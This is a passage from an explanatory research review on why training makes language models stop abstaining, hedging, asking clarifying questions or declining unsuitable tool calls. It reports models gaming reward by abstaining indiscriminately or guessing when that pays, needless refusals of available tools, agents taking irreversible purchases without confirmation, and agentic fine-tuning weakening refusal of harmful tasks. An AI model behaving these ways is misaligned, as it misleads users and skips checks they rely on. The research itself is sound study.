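Larger shares also lowered accuracy on solvable problems in some models. At 50%, average accuracy on these problems fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for Llama, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 0.50 and 0.53. These losses are still smaller than the reward calculation would predict for models that could not detect the flaws. Such models would have maximized reward by abstaining on every problem, so their accuracy would have collapsed.

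At 10%, accuracy mostly fell by 5 points or less. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropped from 0.90 to 0.85. The largest drops were on a set of 40 competition problems, where three of the models lost 7 to 10 points. The smallest model lost 10 but had barely learned to abstain on unanswerable maths, so some of that loss is probably noise rather than an effect of learning to abstain.

### From maths to facts

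The training contained only maths, but the models also abstained more often on factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge.

The test can't show whether the models had become selective or just unwilling to answer questions outside maths. Its 1,032 questions, taken from the SelfAware dataset, are all unanswerable, so a model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would score a perfect 1.00. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.99. The models did keep answering solvable maths problems, but maths was the subject in which training had rewarded answers. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), SelfAware also has 2,337 answerable questions, chosen to resemble the unanswerable ones. Testing the models on those would have distinguished between the two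 explanations.

### Abstention after each stage of training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information. In one example, a user gives a vet's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The benchmark counts a reply as abstention if it avoids a direct answer, including by expressing uncertainty or adding caveats, so its abstention figures include some hedged replies.

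The researchers compared two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, with the chat models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in maths and science, the subjects this training focuses on.

The reward calculation doesn't directly explain this result, because both models (DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1) learned by imitating another model's reasoning, not from rewards for their own answers. They may have picked up the tendency from examples that nearly always end in an answer.

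The tests on Tülu 3, an openly documented series of models, are more informative about rewards because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and then DPO generally increased abstention compared with the base model. The exception was questions with missing context, on which abstention fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few such questions. The last stage, which rewarded correct maths answers and instruction-following that a program could check, reduced abstention overall.

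This sequence fits the idea that models stop abstaining when their training data never call for it. But it doesn't isolate the cause, because nobody repeated the stages with unanswerable questions added. The comparison by Shi and colleagues isolates the cause for the reward stage.

Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed about the same on one set of maths problems and got worse on another. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention in both reasoning models and ordinary chat models.

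### Noticing the flaw and answering anyway

A model that answers an unanswerable question may have failed to detect the flaw, or it may have detected the flaw and answered anyway. The same distinction applied to refusals, where fine-tuned models still represented harm internally but complied more often. Reasoning models provide more evidence because their written reasoning sometimes mentions the flaw.

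In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models unanswerable problems from Shi and colleagues' dataset. They told the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The table shows the results for three of the models.

| Model | Abstained | Gave an answer | Never finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
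| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |

In most of the failures, the models kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit without giving an answer, often returning to the same gap in the problem. A model that fails to abstain therefore does not always answer.

To find out what the models had recognised, the researchers interrupted their reasoning at several points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the unfinished cases, the model answered "I don't know" at least once. The researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many gave the right reason. But this request revealed that the problem had a flaw, so some models may have found it only when prompted.

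Probes avoid this difficulty. The researchers trained them to separate answerable from unanswerable problems. The probes' accuracy rose during the reasoning and passed 80% by the end for most models. As with harm, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

When the probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, they then inserted a reminder not to guess and gave the model a chance to stop early. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's abstention rate on unanswerable problems rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell by only one point. The intervention didn't change any weights, so the model already had much of what it needed to abstain.

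Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, used a judge model to check separately whether a model's reasoning recognised that information was missing and whether its final reply abstained. Training Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking with rewards on data that included problems with missing premises raised its abstention rate from 21.1% to 63.6%. But its reasoning recognised the missing information in 77.8% of cases, so on at least 14% of the questions it recognised the problem and still failed to abstain. When the researchers trained models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, the models abstained in nearly every case where they recognised that information was missing.

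In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify missing information. They also compared the reasoning and ordinary chat versions of six models. The chat versions were better at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the others correctly, while the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering. The researchers attribute this reversal to reasoning training, though the two versions of a model can differ in other ways.

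These findings fit the reward calculation. A reward for the final answer gives the model no incentive to stop when a problem seems to be missing information, because filling it in with an assumption might still produce the expected answer. Continuing is often useful on solvable problems, since information that seems to be missing usually means that the model has misread something.

### The same training with and without unanswerable questions

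Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to abstain and explain what was missing. They began with supervised fine-tuning on 4,600 examples, then used reinforcement fine-tuning with about 30% unanswerable questions. On those, the model earned 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if its explanation matched a reference. On answerable questions, it earned 1 for a right answer and lost 1 for saying "I don't know". (A separate reward covered the format of the reply.)

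They also trained versions with one ingredient changed, including one without the unanswerable data.

| Version | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Full training | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| No unanswerable data | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |

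Removing the unanswerable questions from the training data almost eliminated abstention. This is some of the most direct evidence that training only on answerable questions teaches a model to answer everything, although it comes from one small model. The original model's abstentions were not very useful, since it said "I don't know" more often to answerable questions than to unanswerable ones. Training on the full data made abstention selective.

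The version trained without unanswerable questions also got about 10 percentage points more of the answerable questions right, because it attempted almost all of them. It was correct on about 68% of the questions it attempted, compared with 72% for the fully trained model. The extra correct answers came from questions on which the fully trained model abstained, so some of those abstentions were unnecessary.

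The penalty for needless abstention explains much of the rest. In the earlier calculation, which had no penalty, abstaining on problems with $p = 0.3$ earned more reward than answering once more than 23% of them were unanswerable. With a penalty of 1, and assuming full reward for a correct abstention, the threshold rises to $(1+p)/(2+p)$, or about 57%. The share used in training was 30%, between the two thresholds, so without the penalty the model could gain by abstaining on hard questions indiscriminately, and it did abstain on many more answerable ones.

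Liang and colleagues also tested the fully trained model on two benchmarks not seen in training. On one, its abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, while needless abstention rose only from 15.3% to 16.8%. This is better evidence of selective transfer than a test with only unanswerable questions, but the improvement is much smaller.

### Partial credit for abstaining

A developer can also reward abstention without adding unanswerable questions. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a value $c$ between the two for abstaining. Abstaining then has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the model's chance of being right is below $c$. If $c = 0.4$, for example, a model should abstain on a problem it would solve 30% of the time.

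In practice, ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning could make a model abstain too often. With $c = 0.4$, a small Qwen model ended up abstaining on every training problem. Early in training, when most answers are wrong, a model can easily get more reward by abstaining. Once it always abstains, it produces no right answers for training to reinforce.

The researchers changed the training objective so that it still pushed the model strongly towards solving problems when its success rate was close to zero. They also trained one model at several values of $c$, with an instruction in each prompt specifying how cautious to be. On AIME, a demanding maths competition, the most cautious instruction cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points. A model can therefore learn to abstain on problems that have answers but are too hard for it, without labels identifying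 those problems. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that even a single example can change when a reasoning model abstains.

The maths training also affected other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the model's average score rose from 0.472 to 0.677 as the instruction became more cautious. The score combines the share of unanswerable questions the model catches with the share of its abstentions that are right. The rise is encouraging, but the average alone doesn't show that the model got better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones, because a model that always abstained would score 0.667 on a test with equal numbers of each.

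### Models released in 2026

Recent commercial models vary widely in how often they abstain. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research. Each question included an option to abstain and came in two versions, one with the correct answer among the choices and one with a wrong answer in its place. The table gives results for five of the models.

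| Model | Abstained, correct answer present | Abstained, correct answer missing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol almost never abstained, even when every answer option was wrong, while ChatGPT Astra, from the same company, abstained on most questions. Removing the correct answer made much less difference than the choice of model, raising abstention by about 5 points on average. The increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

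Abstaining when the correct answer is available isn't always a mistake, because the model may not be able to tell which answer is correct. The published rates imply that when the correct answer was available and the model chose an answer, Astra was right about 92% of the time and Sol about 58%. Astra seems to have answered mainly when it could identify the correct answer, while Sol seems to have guessed when it couldn't.

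The test is small, and language models wrote and validated the questions, with no check by an Arctic specialist. It is also easier for a model to choose an option to abstain than to object unprompted. Wilcox and colleagues caution that their results don't explain why the models behave differently, so the results don't show that Sol almost always answers because its training lacked unanswerable questions.

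## Why do models stop hedging and asking questions?

A model that is unsure can hedge or ask a question, both of which are milder than withholding an answer. If a user types "How long do I boil them?", the model could hedge ("about ten minutes, if you mean eggs") or ask what is in the pan. Chat models have tended to give a time without doing either.

If the fine-tuning examples contained no hedges or questions, that absence could explain why the model stops producing them. Preference training discourages hedging more directly, because its data includes hedged replies that are marked as worse than the alternative. DPO makes the rejected reply less likely, and reinforcement fine-tuning has much the same effect when the reward model scores hedged replies poorly.

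Selection can also produce an absence. Suppose a share $h$ of a model's replies are hedged, and a developer samples two replies to each prompt, keeps the better one, and trains the model until it hedges as often as the kept replies do. If a hedged reply beats a plain one with probability $q$, the new share is

$$h' = h^2 + 2h(1-h)q.$$

With $h = 20\%$ and $q = 45\%$, hedging falls to 18.4% after one round and about 8% after ten. With $q = 5\%$, it falls to 5.6% after one round and below 1% after two. Someone who saw only the last set of examples would think hedging had been left out.

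### How strong is the preference against doubt?

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families on 284 multiple-choice questions. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt. When prompted to express certainty or doubt, the models did so far more often but leaned towards certainty, and 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

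To find the cause, the researchers compared models at different stages of training. The base models, and a GPT-3 model with only supervised fine-tuning, expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the versions with preference training did the reverse. This points to preference training as the cause, but OpenAI's models are closed, so other differences between the versions may have contributed.

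The researchers then counted hedges in four public preference datasets. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen replies and 5.02% of the rejected ones, so annotators chose a hedged reply about 47% of the time. Expressions of strong certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected replies. Annotators therefore seem to have favoured plain statements over both hedged and strongly certain ones.

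A reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger bias. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. Under the standard formula for turning rewards into preferences, reply A beats reply B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, so the gap of 5.89 between plain statements and expressions of doubt means the plain reply wins 99.7% of the time. Capital cities are an extreme case, since a hedge about a well-known fact is usually out of place, but a reward model can evidently turn a slight tendency in its data into a near-certain penalty.

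The annotators' 47% may not reflect a dislike of doubt. Hedged replies are probably wrong more often, so an annotator who simply picked the right answer would reject more of them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by adding only "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the same answer. They tested five reward models, including the one that Zhou and colleagues had used and the top model in a current ranking. All five preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, though a good reward model should do the opposite. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer over a wrong one dropped by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged.

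Fein and colleagues could remove much of this bias without retraining. Much as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal, they found a direction $\mathbf{p}$ (scaled to length 1) that separates hedged answers from plain ones, and took it out of each activation $\mathbf{h}$:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

Afterwards, the reward models scored plain answers higher on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they had ranked wrongly. The models already contained some information about their own reliability, which the bias had masked.

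According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models favour vague statements much more than people do. A vague reply avoids specifics without admitting doubt, so a language model trained with such a reward model could become less precise and less open about its uncertainty.

Preference training doesn't always make models write less cautiously. In tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, Tülu 3 generally abstained or added caveats more often after DPO. But the probabilities a model assigns to its answers can still become more extreme. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) followed four openly documented families of small models, including Tülu 3, from supervised fine-tuning to preference training. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the average probability of the chosen option and the share of correct choices grew by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly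 changed.

Losing hedges matters because people trust an answer without one about as much as an answer that sounds certain. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants the openings of replies to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. When the opening expressed neither certainty nor doubt, participants relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time, about as often as when it expressed certainty. They chose to look up about 90% of the answers that began with doubt.

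### Why clarifying questions lose

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared how often GPT-3.5 and human experts check that they and the other person understand each other. For 300 conversations from emotional support, language teaching and charity fundraising, GPT-3.5 wrote its own version of each of the expert's messages, given the same conversation history. GPT-4 then labelled clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the experts' to contain one of these.

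The researchers separated the stages of training by first training Mistral 7B on UltraChat, a set of example conversations, and then running DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of synthetic preferences. The table shows the share of each kind of message in the emotional-support conversations.

| Writer | Follow-up questions | Clarifying questions | Acknowledgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporter | 27.9% | 3.1% | 12.9% |
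| GPT-3.5 | 10.8% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Mistral after supervised fine-tuning | 20.0% | 0.5% | 12.1% |
| Mistral after DPO | 16.0% | 0.9% | 19.1% |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training erodes these three behaviours, but their main evidence is about when the model uses them rather than how often. They measured how often the model and the human did the same thing at the same point, corrected for chance. This agreement didn't change systematically during supervised fine-tuning, but it fell steadily during DPO for all three behaviours. Mistral asked slightly more clarifying questions after DPO, but they were so rare at both stages that the rise could be noise. In a separate comparison of Llama 7B models trained on human feedback, the three behaviours did become less frequent, by an average of 12.1% after DPO and 7.0% after reinforcement fine-tuning.

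The datasets suggest that models stop asking questions partly because their training data contains few examples and partly because preference ratings favor replies without questions. Only 11.8% of the UltraChat samples had a question anywhere in the assistant's replies, so Mistral was trained on few examples of asking. In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. About 43% of the replies with a question were therefore preferred, which is a somewhat stronger bias than the one Zhou and colleagues found against hedges. These counts include every question, even a polite "Does that help?", so they are weak evidence about clarifying questions.

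Clarifying questions are at a disadvantage when judges compare single replies. A question helps only after the user answers it, and the judge doesn't see what follows, so the question looks unfinished next to a complete answer.

Telling a model to ask more questions didn't make it ask them when a human would. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary, follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of its messages, well above the human rate. Its clarifying questions rose to 1.2%, but they coincided with the human supporter's slightly less often than expected by chance.

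Models may ask clarifying questions more often now than they did in 2023. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes such questions as still rare in practice, while Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Is That Clear?* that assistants increasingly ask them. Both could be true, because the rate was so close to zero in 2023 that it could have risen and still be low.

### When does a guess pay?

Overconfidence may also have sources besides preference data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that it persists because developers use tests that reward guessing by giving no credit for "I don't know". Reinforcement fine-tuning on solvable maths problems also rewards guessing.

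Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right then expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. At $t = 0.75$ a mistake costs 3 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. At $t = 0$ mistakes cost nothing and guessing always pays.

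"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and which model to release, although the benchmarks themselves don't change a model's weights.

For example, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on a set of factual questions. But o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

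*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports a test of a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But when the question stated a one-point penalty for mistakes, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

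### Objections to the grading argument

Right-or-wrong grading explains guessing better than it explains the loss of hedges. A grader that checks only the final answer would give "I think it's B" the same mark as "B", so this grading need not discourage hedging. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstaining leaves out hedged answers. The bias in reward models explains the loss of hedges more directly.

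Benchmark incentives don't determine what a developer does. GPT-5-mini abstained often even though this lowered its accuracy scores, and the commercial models that Wilcox and colleagues tested differed widely in how often they abstained.

The proposed remedy depends on a stated confidence threshold. Users rarely give one, as Kalai and colleagues point out, so a model that performed well with a threshold might still guess in ordinary use. Some models also ignore the threshold when they get one. Moon gave 12 versions of small open models the threshold rule as worded in the 2026 article. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the option to abstain rather than to the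 penalty for a wrong answer.

To test whether the models just couldn't estimate how likely they were to be correct, Moon showed them one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04.

This is a serious problem for tests that rely on instructions alone, but a smaller one for the claim that grading shapes models. The four leading models in the 2026 article abstained more at higher thresholds, though at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored below a model that always abstains. Developers have also had little reason to train models for a rule that few benchmarks use.

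Training models directly to answer only above a given confidence threshold has had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, where it should have answered more often than at 0.5, it answered 17% of questions instead of 31%. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to over 90%. A version trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but the same added line also made it answer more often. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to train a single model for every threshold, which also failed, apparently because sampling thresholds across the full range made the training signal too noisy.

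### Training models to doubt and to ask

A developer could instead add calibrated doubt to the training data, so that stated confidence matches the chance of being right. Moon tried this on OLMo 3 with TriviaQA questions. Two of the three trained copies stated 29% confidence for about 99% of their answers. They were less overconfident than before, but users couldn't tell which answers to check because nearly every answer had the same stated confidence. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to use 14 different levels of confidence.

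Even when a model learns to express uncertainty well, the improvement may be limited to what it was trained on. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) found that teaching a model to express confidence on one task didn't reliably transfer to other ways of reporting it. Training on several tasks and subjects together worked better and brought some improvement beyond the training data. The paper leaves to later work whether such training would also make a model abstain more appropriately.

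Training a model on examples of clarifying questions can even make it worse at asking them. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), models had to ask for missing information before completing a writing task. Supervised fine-tuning on synthetic conversations lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.51 to 0.47 and Qwen 2.5's from 0.50 to 0.46, while reinforcement fine-tuning raised Qwen's to 0.65. The synthetic conversations showed the models what asking looks like but apparently didn't teach them what to ask in a new situation.

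Reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't always work better than supervised fine-tuning, though. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested models on ambiguous references that took one or more questions to resolve. On cases that needed two questions, a supervised fine-tuned model answered at the right point 89.1% of the time, compared with 64.7% for one of the reinforcement methods. In one run of another reinforcement method, the model stopped asking a second question partway through training. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three, and still earned an average reward of 0.88. If guessing after one question earns nearly as much reward as asking another, training does little to keep the model asking a second.

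Developers can also change the preference data to judge questions by the answers they lead to. In *Let Me Clarify*, Zhang and colleagues simulate the user's next turns, score each possible question by the accuracy of the final answer, and use those scores for DPO. Training still selects for higher-scoring replies, but without the bias against replies that only help in later turns.

Asking more questions also has a downside for users. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people make everyday decisions with an assistant that either asked clarifying questions or didn't. Those who got questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they also spent less time checking the replies and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke constraints the users had set.

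## What does a model learn when every example contains a tool call?

A model that can use software tools also has to handle requests that leave something out. The developer lists the available functions, usually in the system prompt, with each one's name, description and parameters. The model either replies in text or writes a call, such as `get_weather(city="Leeds")`. The surrounding software runs the call and returns the result, which the model uses to answer the user.

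Declining here means not making a call. This is right when no function does what the user wants, or when the user hasn't given a detail the function requires. For example, a shop's assistant with no weather function should say it can't look up the forecast, and a booking assistant should ask for a missing date. If every training example contains a call that works, the training data includes neither situation.

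### How developers noticed the gap

Developers have built large datasets of tool calls for small models to imitate. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write requests and matching calls, and kept an example only if its call had a valid format, ran without errors and returned a result that fitted the request. This produced 60,000 examples, but a process that tests each example by running its call can't produce one where the right action is to make no call.

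The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark, includes requests that none of the available functions can handle. In June 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo declined only 2% of them in its function-calling mode. To prepare their own models for such requests, researchers made 8,000 more training examples by removing a needed function or a required parameter from existing ones. The target response in these examples was an empty call or a short explanation.

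In *Hammer*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on the published 60,000 examples. They noticed that as the models got better at writing accurate calls, the models got worse at detecting when no function was suitable. They therefore removed the correct function from 7,500 of the examples and made an empty list the target. In a test on a small Qwen model, increasing the share of altered examples improved detection but made calls less accurate. Overall performance was best when the share was about 10%, though they say the best share may differ for other models and datasets.

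Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara found in *When2Call* (2025) that most public training datasets still had far more examples of calling a tool than of not calling one. Only one, Glaive v2, included requests with missing information or no suitable function. They wrote a test of 3,652 questions with four possible replies to each: a tool call, a follow-up question, a statement that the model can't answer, and a direct answer. Every question needed a tool, so the direct answer was always wrong.

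When a question came with no functions at all, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still preferred a call 67% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 23%. But only the Llama models called tools almost regardless of the question. The Qwen models often avoided an unsuitable call, then made up an answer or asked for more information instead of admitting that they couldn't help. A model can therefore learn when not to call a tool without learning what to do instead. Ross and colleagues blame the training data, but they inferred this from public datasets and couldn't inspect what Meta and Alibaba had used.

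*When2Call* provides more direct evidence by training base models on public tool-use data, with and without examples from its own training set. The table shows the models' results on the Berkeley leaderboard.

| Training | Accurate calls, 4B model | Correct declining, 4B model | Accurate calls, 8B model | Correct declining, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 57.9% | 41.1% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
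| Supervised training with added examples | 51.7% | 67.5% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| Preference training with added examples | 54.0% | 77.4% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

The added supervised examples made both models decline more often, including when they should have made a call. Preference training avoided most of these mistaken refusals.

Newer models still call functions that don't fit. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that when no function fit, leading models correctly made no call in 80.2% of cases on average, compared with 62.5% for open models. The lack of training examples without a call is probably not the only reason. When a reward depends only on the final answer, an unnecessary call doesn't lower it, and in the paper's experiments the number of calls rose by 65% during reinforcement fine-tuning. Also rewarding the model for making fewer calls cut them by more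 than 60% without lowering accuracy.

### From too few calls to too many

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) ran into both errors in one project. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct with LoRA on 5,976 examples from a simulated office, where an assistant manages email, a calendar and a task list. The training data also included 15,001 examples from three public tool-use collections. The model's success rate on new office tasks of the same kinds rose from 53% to 99%.

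On the Berkeley leaderboard, however, its score for accurate calls fell from 88.0 to 31.4. The original model made a call on all 400 simple Python prompts, but the trained model did so on only 26. In 255 of the other cases, it replied that it didn't have access to a function that the prompt had provided.

The researchers traced this to stock phrases in the public data, such as "I don't have access to tools that...". They call these refusal templates, although the phrases are about missing tools rather than harmful requests. One collection alone, Nvidia's Nemotron-Agentic, had about 780 examples containing them, nearly 4% of the whole training mix. About 16% of all examples also began without a tool call. The office test did not reveal the problem because each of its tasks either needed a call or was obviously off-topic.

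Kovalenko and Redchych then removed 1,751 public examples with such phrases and limited how many of the rest could begin without a call. They also removed an arithmetic question that the office data had answered in text. A model trained on the filtered data scored 84.8 for accurate calls. They made the three changes together, so the recovery can't be credited to removing the phrases alone.

Filtering produced the opposite error, in which the model called functions that didn't fit the request. All 14,999 public examples in the new mix contained a call, and the model declined 180 of the leaderboard's 240 requests that had no suitable function, compared with 213 for the original model. It called a function for the internal rate of return when a user asked for an external rate of return, and a mortgage calculator when a user asked about compound interest.

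The office data included some requests that needed no tool, so it had some examples of declining. However, the training data had no requests for which a function looked suitable but wasn't.

The size of the effect depended on the model. After training on the same filtered data, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's rate of correct refusals fell from 81% to 35%. Falcon3-3B, from another model family, was already poor at declining and stayed at about 34%.

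### Which examples brought declining back?

Kovalenko and Redchych tried two kinds of counterexample. For the first, they removed the necessary function from 299 office tasks, about a tenth of the total, and used a short explanation as the target reply. This resembles the method used in 2024.

The second kind was a near miss, in which the model is offered a function on the right topic that can't do the job. To make these, the researchers took public requests that called for a function and swapped all the supplied functions for one to three others on a similar topic. The original Qwen model declined 3,831 of the 6,000 resulting prompts they gave it. They replaced other public examples with 1,500 of the declined prompts, using the original model's replies as targets.

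| Training data | Calls on 400 prompts that need one | Declines on 240 prompts with no suitable function | Score for accurate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 400 | 213 | 88.0 |
| Unfiltered | 26 | 230 | 31.4 |
| Filtered | 400 | 180 | 84.8 |
| Filtered, with missing-function examples | 400 | 180 | 87.0 |
| Filtered, with near misses | 400 | 215 | 86.7 |

The model trained on the unfiltered data had the most correct declines in the table, but only because it declined almost everything. The near misses raised the rate of correct declines from 75.0% to 89.6% without making the model decline the simple prompts unnecessarily. The missing-function examples didn't change the result on those 240 requests, and they lowered the rate from 74.4% to 66.4% on a separate set written by users.

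The missing-function examples did help with some office tasks that asked the assistant to reply to someone who had never written. The model handled 19% of these tasks correctly after training on the filtered data, and 58% with the missing-function examples added. Both the examples and the office tasks lack something needed to complete the request.

Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that whether a behaviour transfers depends on the cue that triggers it, not on its label. Both kinds of counterexample are labelled "decline", but the cue in one is a missing function, while the cue in the other is a plausible function that doesn't do what the user asked. A model that has learned to decline in response to the first cue won't necessarily decline in response to the second.

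The comparison doesn't isolate the cue, though. The 299 tasks, each recorded in two formats, gave about 600 examples, far fewer than the 1,500 near misses. The near misses also came from more varied sources, and their replies came from the original model. That model was already good at declining near misses, so the training may have mostly preserved an existing ability. A fairer test would use equal numbers of both kinds of example, with the same sources and the same author for the replies.

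Results from smaller models also complicate the conclusion. The missing-function examples raised correct declining by 8 points in Qwen3-1.7B and 5 points in Phi-4-mini, so some of the behaviour transferred to the other cue. Falcon3-3B, however, declined far too often. In a simulated online shop whose functions it had not seen in training, its calls fell from 6.2 per task to almost none. Training on the label can evidently make a model less likely to act in general, especially a small model.

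Penalising the wrong reply didn't teach the model to judge whether a function was suitable either. It only made the model readier to make calls. In one variant, the researchers continued training the filtered model on pairs in which a call was right and a stock phrase for declining was wrong. This lowered the probability of the phrase, and correct declining on the 240 requests fell to 36%.

### The cost in asking for confirmation

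The near misses weakened another kind of caution. The office data taught the model to ask the user before doing anything irreversible, such as deleting an event or sending an email. The online shop tested whether the model would also ask before paying, cancelling an order or requesting a refund.

The original model took 7 of these actions without confirmation over 547 tasks. It took 24 after training on the filtered data, 42 with the missing-function examples, and 64 with the near misses. Its success rate on purchases also fell from 32% to 7% with the near misses.

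The rise from 7 to 24 fits the idea that a learned behaviour depends on the cue it was trained with. The model had learned to confirm actions involving particular office functions, and the shop's functions had different names. The researchers described each function's effects in the prompt and renamed the office functions in a third of the office examples, but this lowered the count only to 19.

The further rise to 64 is harder to explain, because the near misses weren't about confirmation. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the near misses made the model better at choosing between calling and declining but worse at the step in between, where it should ask. Most of these comparisons come from a single training run, so the exact counts could change with another seed.

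### Does training on agent tasks weaken refusal?

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools. Developers usually train agents on successful demonstrations of harmless tasks, so the training data contains no refusals. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on such demonstrations and measured how many harmful tasks each model completed and how many it refused, before and after training.

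| Model and type of task | Completed before | Completed after | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 23.8% | 61.9% | 31.8% | 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 27.0% | 54.0% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
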